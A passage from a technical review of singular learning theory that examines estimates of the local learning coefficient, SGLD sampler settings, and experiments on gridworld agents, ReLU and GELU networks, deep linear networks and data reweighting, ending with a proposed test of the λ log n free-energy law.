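The theorem's proof also assumes that the episodes are independent and that the sequence of policies is fixed in advance, but in ordinary training each policy depends on earlier episodes. Each term of G_n still has mean G(w) given the earlier episodes, so martingale methods may be able to extend the proof to this case.

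### The gridworld experiment

In the experiment, an agent, the mouse, had to reach a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest, and the discount factor was 0.98. Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with a basic policy gradient method. The environment had only 14,520 states, so they could compute the regret exactly.

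Training usually stayed on a plateau for a long time and then moved quickly to a better policy. The table gives LLC estimates from 25 training runs.

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

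The estimates rose as the regret fell, which the theory predicted. Stopping a run at the second stage would produce an agent that heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it had the highest proportion of runs with two transitions. When they raised the discount factor to 0.99, with the cheese placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, training skipped the second stage.

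The network does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. It uses ReLU and max pooling, so it is not analytic. Its softmax output also gives every action a positive probability, but an optimal policy never moves away from the cheese, so no finite weights are optimal. A Gaussian prior can then make the penalty grow like (log n)², as it does for a classifier with a gap between its classes.

The transition also happens much later than a Bayesian one would. In theory, the posterior switches from the first policy to the second when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. The estimates of λ differ by 98, and the regrets differ by at least 0.02 because the first policy wastes about half its moves after reaching one wall. The posterior should therefore switch by about 53,000 episodes, or within the first six gradient steps, since each step uses at least 9,600 episodes.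 A formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs puts the actual transition near step 990, after about 9.5 million episodes.

A prior could delay the Bayesian switch this long only if it favoured the first policy by nearly 190,000 in log probability, so the optimizer is a more likely cause of the delay. The experiment therefore supports the predicted order of the policies but not the predicted sample size. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between their posterior and gradient descent remains unproved.

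### Reweighting data to choose a solution

If the data distribution affects which solution the posterior favours, researchers can try to choose the distribution that produces the solution they want. Wang and Murfet (2026) do this in *Patterning* using susceptibilities, which are responses to small changes in the data and were also measured by Hitchcock and colleagues. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, so that a small change dh in the example weights changes the measured quantities by χ dh. They then use the matrix's pseudoinverse to find the smallest reweighting that should produce a target change in those quantities.

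Wang and Murfet tested the method on the induction circuit of a language model with three million parameters. This circuit lets a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each value. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and multiplying by 2 or 4 made it form sooner.

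A second experiment used two rules for classifying strings of parentheses. The Nested rule accepts only properly nested strings, and the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Every training example satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could fit the data perfectly with either rule. Wang and Murfet tested the networks on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, where high accuracy indicates that a network follows the Nested rule.

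They added strings predicted to raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of Nested | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction, but only the first had the intended effect on the LLC. The second lowered the LLC estimates of both solutions, especially Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation to hold.

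Their explanation assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis, and the experiment gives it some support. For each dataset, they trained 100 networks, one for each combination of ten random seeds and ten shuffles of the data. Shuffling the data doesn't change the posterior, so any differences between shuffles must come from the optimizer.

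The limiting LLC can't explain these results. If both solutions fit every example exactly, as the argument assumes, no other parameter gives a lower loss on any example. Reweighting the examples by positive, bounded factors then changes K by at most a constant factor, which leaves the LLC unchanged. The same holds for adding more strings of types already in the data. The measured changes must therefore come from the finite precision of the estimates, as did the gradual rise from 0.53 to 0.98 in the two-source example, where λ was 1 throughout.

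## What estimates on networks show

An estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the sampler as well as on the loss. Wang and Murfet changed the data in ways that should have left the limiting LLC unchanged, but their estimates changed. Estimates from any ReLU network or language model may also partly reflect the sampler, and only a few experiments have an exact value to compare with.

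### The estimator

At inverse temperature β, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w). If we average the total loss nL_n(w) over this posterior, and then average over β from 0 to 1, we get the free energy exactly. Watanabe's paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion proves that the single temperature β = 1/log n already gives the right answer to leading order. Lau and colleagues turned this into an estimator for one trained network with weights w*:

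λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The average is over weights with density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2). The γ term is a Gaussian factor that favours weights near w*, and it replaces the small ball in the LLC's definition.

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ near w*, the density of prior mass at excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Multiplying by exp(−nβt) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the average excess loss is λ. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers the result by about (m−1)/log(nβ), which is 0.09 for m = 2 and a million data points.

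The small β reduces the effect of noise in the data. For a regular model with d parameters, the expected estimate is (1 − β)d/2 if w* is the true optimum. This is zero at β = 1, but 93% of d/2 at β = 1/log n with a million data points. If w* is instead the minimum of the training loss, as it roughly is in practice, the estimate for a regular model is d/2 for any β.

To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on minibatches with added noise. With step size η and minibatch loss L_B, each step is

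change in w = −(η/2)(nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)) + Gaussian noise of variance η

Minibatches make large models affordable, but at a fixed step size no theorem guarantees that the samples follow the intended density.

### Which directions an estimate includes

A quadratic loss shows what the settings do. The true LLC counts ½ for every direction with positive curvature h, however small h is. With a perfect sampler, the estimator counts

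½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

so directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) hardly contribute. For a million data points and γ = 1, that threshold is 0.000014. A short chain has a similar effect. If the pull is weak and the chain starts at w*, then after T steps a direction contributes ½(1 − exp(−ηnβhT)).

For a quadratic loss, the estimate is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold determined by the researcher's settings. A degenerate loss and a quadratic loss with many tiny curvatures can give the same estimate.

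Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low, and if they are too large, numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge. As a check, they calculate the probability that an exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), would accept each step, and they aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. In their guide, they advise increasing the step size when the average is below this range, but this must be a mistake, since larger steps make the errors worse. They also discard the samples each chain draws before its loss stops rising.

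### The ReLU and SiLU comparison of 2020

Murfet and colleagues compared ReLU and sharpened SiLU before this local estimator existed. Their learner had two inputs, five hidden units and an output bias, for 21 parameters. The true function was a sum of three, four or five ReLU or SiLU units arranged symmetrically around the origin. They sampled the whole posterior, using a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 50 on each weight, and estimated λ as the slope of the average total loss against 1/β.

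The last column below gives the ReLU network's λ, calculated by counting constraints. Each true unit adds 3/2 and the output bias adds 1/2, and surplus units can switch off without increasing λ.

| True units | ReLU estimate | SiLU estimate | λ for ReLU, by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 | 8 |

The estimates are too low to be the true coefficients. For the analytic SiLU network, we can check this with Muta and Imaizumi's inequality, by which 2λ is at least the rank of the Hessian. At every optimal parameter, at least one unit's output varies with the input, because the true function isn't constant. Changing that unit's outgoing weight changes the network's output by a non-constant function, and changing the output bias changes it by a constant. These two changes are linearly independent, so the rank is at least 2 and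 λ is at least 1.

For five true ReLU units with distinct kinks, K is quadratic in 16 directions and constant along the five rescalings, so the correct value is 8. Murfet and colleagues noticed that their value for five units was far below 8, but took this as evidence that K does not behave like a quadratic near the optimal set.

More likely, the sampled posterior had learned only the output bias. With 1,000 data points and β near 0.1, nβ is about 100. For four true units, the best constant prediction has an excess loss of only 0.038, so ignoring all four units lowers the log posterior by about 4. Fitting them lowers the log prior mass by roughly 30, because a prior this wide puts very little mass near the right slopes. A learner that fits only a constant has λ = 1/2, and every estimate in the table is slightly above 1/2.

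If so, the close agreement between the activations is no evidence about the effect of ReLU's kink, because neither network was using its hidden units. The straight-line fits, with R² of 0.98 to 0.99, are no evidence about it either, because a model that learns a constant also gives a straight line.

### Hessian rank in GELU and ReLU networks

Muta and Imaizumi's inequality follows from a change of coordinates. If the Hessian at a local minimum has rank r, the new coordinates split the excess loss into |u|² + R(v), where u has r coordinates and R is never negative. Dropping R can only enlarge the low-loss region, so it cannot increase λ. Since |u|² alone has λ = r/2, the LLC is at least r/2.

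The inequality can be strict. One of their examples is a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs whose true map has rank 1. At the most degenerate optimum they consider, the Hessian has rank 12 and 2λ is 14, because two further constraints appear only at fourth order. (For another linear network they print λ = 1/2 at a point where the rank is 2, which would contradict the theorem. Their own formula gives λ = 1 there.)

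This proof does not require the loss to be analytic. A Hessian that is continuous near the minimum is enough to make the loss strongly convex in u for each nearby v, and the same volume bound follows. The inequality therefore applies to many ReLU losses, including the shifted ReLU whose third derivative jumps.

Muta and Imaizumi experimented on three nonlinear networks, each with three inputs and one output, and set the true function to zero. Two had one hidden layer, with 5 or 10 units, and the third had five hidden layers with 3 to 7 units each. They built five optimal parameters for each network. In the first, every unit in the last hidden layer had an outgoing weight of zero. In each later one, they gave one more of these units incoming weights of zero instead and left its outgoing weight free.

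They ran SGLD on 1,024 Gaussian inputs with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0003, using all the inputs at every step. Each chain had 2,500 steps, and they discarded the first 750. In the GELU networks, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues, but the ReLU results were less clear.

The sampler alone could produce apparent violations with either activation. Here nβ is 148, so a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes only about 40% of its ½ to the estimate, while the rank counts it in full. The chain also drifts in flat directions, typically ending about 0.7 from its starting point even with the pull. That distance is comparable to the random weights themselves, so the chain may sample regions with a different LLC. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ̂ to decide which small eigenvalues to treat as zero, but the theorem's bound on the rank uses the true λ and is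 not guaranteed to hold for an estimate.

The exact values for the network with five hidden units show that kinks are a separate problem. At the first parameter, no unit is at its kink for every input, and averaging over Gaussian inputs makes the loss smooth. The rank is 5 and λ is 5/2 for both activations, so any violation at this parameter must come from the sampler.

At the second parameter, one unit has zero incoming weights and a nonzero outgoing weight q. With GELU, the rank is 7 and λ is 7/2. With ReLU, the loss also curves upwards along seven coordinate axes, but it has extra zeros nearby. The first unit can copy another unit's incoming weights w_j at a small scale s, and the other unit can cancel it with an outgoing weight of −qs:

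q·ReLU(s w_j·x) − qs·ReLU(w_j·x) = 0

These zeros lower λ to 3, so 2λ is 6, which is less than the number of upward-curving axes. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the loss has no Hessian at that point. Automatic differentiation still returns one, usually with rank 4, because software usually sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, which removes the three incoming-weight directions. The lower rank makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so this convention can't explain a violation, but comparing this rank with 2λ doesn't test the theorem.

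The theorem therefore fails at kinks, but the experiment can't distinguish the effect of this failure from sampling error. Repeating the experiment with longer chains, at parameters away from the kinks, would separate the two.

### Deep linear networks

The best check of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no activation function. Their loss is highly singular even though their output is linear in the input, and Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for λ at any depth. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares estimates with this formula on randomly generated deep linear networks. The table gives results for three of the paper's six size classes.

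| Approximate parameters | Networks | Data points | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 99 | 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 54 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 |

The estimates closely followed the exact values at every size, including when the chain started from weights that gradient descent had found, which is how researchers use the estimator in practice. Some chains diverged, and the largest networks needed much smaller steps than the smallest ones.

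This is strong evidence that well-tuned SGLD can recover a learning coefficient in a very large singular model. We learn much less from it about the conditions of Watanabe's theorems, because these networks satisfy nearly all of them. Their loss is analytic, the truth is realizable and the data are independent. The labels also contained no noise, so the benchmark tests the volume law and the sampler but not the half of the proof that controls fluctuations.

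Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the smallest LLC on the optimal set, but the estimates came from chains started at random optimal points. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but said they didn't know. They can differ, as in Muta and Imaizumi's small linear network, where the LLC is 7 at some optimal points and 10.5 at another. An estimate above the formula's value could therefore be correct for the point where its chain started.

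Furman and Lau also tested a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, on datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. SGLD, which uses minibatches, gave nearly the same estimates as MALA, which uses the full dataset at each step, and SGLD was much faster on large datasets. Minibatches therefore added little error, but two samplers with the same step size can share other errors, and there was no exact value to check the estimates against. In another test, they rescaled the layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate didn't change, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match.

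They wrote that accuracy on nonlinear networks would remain an open question until mathematicians derived more exact values. Some now exist. Cullen and colleagues have a formula for networks with one hidden layer and the activation x². For d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, a typical solution has

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2

as long as K(d + p − 1) is below pd(d + 1)/2. With 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units, λ is 100, compared with 105 for a regular model with as many parameters. This would make a good nonlinear benchmark, although x² is analytic and so can't test the effect of a kink.

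### Images and text

Nobody knows the true LLC of a network trained on real data. Lau and colleagues say they therefore cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, and they compare estimates only between similar training runs. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss had fallen to zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell those runs apart.

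These estimates probably depend on the length of the chain. In the learning-rate experiments, Lau and colleagues ran 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, with a pull toward the trained weights of strength γ = 1. That pull would need about ten million steps to have any effect, so the chain stayed near the trained weights only because it was short. With 50,000 training images, a direction of curvature 1 would add ½ to the estimate in a long enough chain, and it reaches about 94% of that by the end of this one. A direction of curvature 0.1 reaches only 24%. A lower estimate could therefore mean that the network has more degenerate directions or that its curvatures are smaller. Either could accompany better generalization, but only more degenerate directions would lower the LLC itself.

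They used the same sampler settings for every run in a group, which makes the comparisons fairer. They also removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and report that both were rare.

A ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits, had estimates of around 1,000. As Lau and colleagues expected, training it with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find weights with low local free energy, gave lower estimates than training it with ordinary SGD. Estimates of around 1,000 aren't evidence of singularity, even though they are tiny compared with d/2, because a quadratic loss with about 2,000 curvatures above the threshold would give the same estimate.

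Lau and colleagues trained a transformer ten times from different random seeds, on about 5 billion tokens of text each time. The transformer had 3.4 million parameters and two attention layers, with no other hidden layers. The estimates varied little between seeds and were a small fraction of the parameter count.

This experiment used a much stronger pull, γ = 100, with β = 1/log 100. If n was also 100 in the estimator, the threshold γ/(nβ) is 4.6. Any direction with curvature well below 4.6 then contributes in proportion to its curvature, and the estimate approaches a weighted sum of curvatures, which is an ordinary measure of flatness. Lau and colleagues note that their estimator resembles the flatness measures used in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomized predictors. The measurement is repeatable, since the seeds agree, but a different γ could give a different and equally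 repeatable number.

Changes in an LLC estimate during training can be informative even if its absolute value isn't. In deep linear networks, Furman and Lau found that the estimate rose each time the network learned a map of higher rank. Cullen and colleagues found that it tracked the onset of generalization in networks learning modular addition, and they cite work by Hoogland and colleagues that relates changes in the LLC of small language models to new linguistic abilities. Wang and Murfet used measurements from the same kind of posterior to choose training data, and Hitchcock and colleagues did so with susceptibilities.

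Results like these are good evidence that the measurements are useful. They don't show that the free energy of these networks follows λ log n, because the estimator returns a number whether or not the volume law holds. For example, the flat loss exp(−1/w²) has a true exponent of zero, but the estimator returns a small positive value. That value would keep falling as n grows, which can't be seen from a single estimate.

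### An experiment on the λ log n law

Testing the law requires free energies at several sample sizes for a ReLU network whose λ is known. The closest experiment is by Murfet and colleagues, who plotted prediction error against 1/n for small networks. They sampled only the last two layers, with 18 weights, and froze the earlier layers at values found by gradient descent. When the truth was realizable and they used full-batch training, straight lines fitted this method's results with R² of at least 0.95. But in one case the slope was 9.7, although λ for the two sampled linear layers can't exceed 4.5. The slope therefore wasn't a learning coefficient, evidently because the frozen layers added error of their own.

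A better test could use a true function made of three ReLU units with distinct kinks, two inputs uniform on a square, and no output bias. Counting constraints gives λ = 4.5 and m = 1 for every learner with at least three hidden units. Small noise, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1, and a uniform prior between −2 and 2 would avoid the weak signal and very wide prior of the 2020 comparison.

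For each dataset, the researcher would calculate F_n − nL_n(w0) by averaging the total loss over many temperatures between β = 0 and β = 1. The shortcut of using only β = 1/log n isn't suitable because it assumes the law being tested. The table gives the predicted rise in F_n − nL_n(w0) for each tenfold increase in n.

| Learner's hidden units | Parameters | Rise if λ = 4.5 | Rise if the coefficient is d/2 |
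|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 10.4 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 10.4 | 46.1 |

The random remainder should have a standard deviation of about 2. With 100 datasets at n = 10,000 and 100 at n = 1,000,000, the estimated slope of the free energy against log n would have a standard error of about 0.07, small enough to separate these predictions easily. Each surplus unit in a wider learner should raise the free energy by at most 2.5 at every n, without changing the slope. Chains that find only one ordering of the hidden units would shift the estimated free energy by a constant, which also wouldn't change the slope.

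If the slope were wrong, repeating the calculation with K(w) in place of the sampled loss would show which half of the proof had failed. If the slope is 4.5 with K(w) but not with the sampled loss, the noise is responsible. The researcher could also measure the error on fresh data, where n times the excess loss should approach 4.5.

Distinct kinks are the easy case for ReLU, because the loss is nearly quadratic across the optimal set. A harder test would use the earlier example of two units that share one true kink, with a prior that keeps both units switched on. For each tenfold increase in n, the free energy should rise by 3.1 if λ = 4/3, as the direct calculation gives, or by 2.3 if λ = 1, as Aoyagi's formula gives. The model has only four parameters if we use the slopes and kink positions directly, so numerical integration could replace the sampler. If the free energy has slope 4/3 against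 ln n, that would confirm the free energy formula in a case where the fluctuation has no limit on the optimal set and Watanabe's proof fails.
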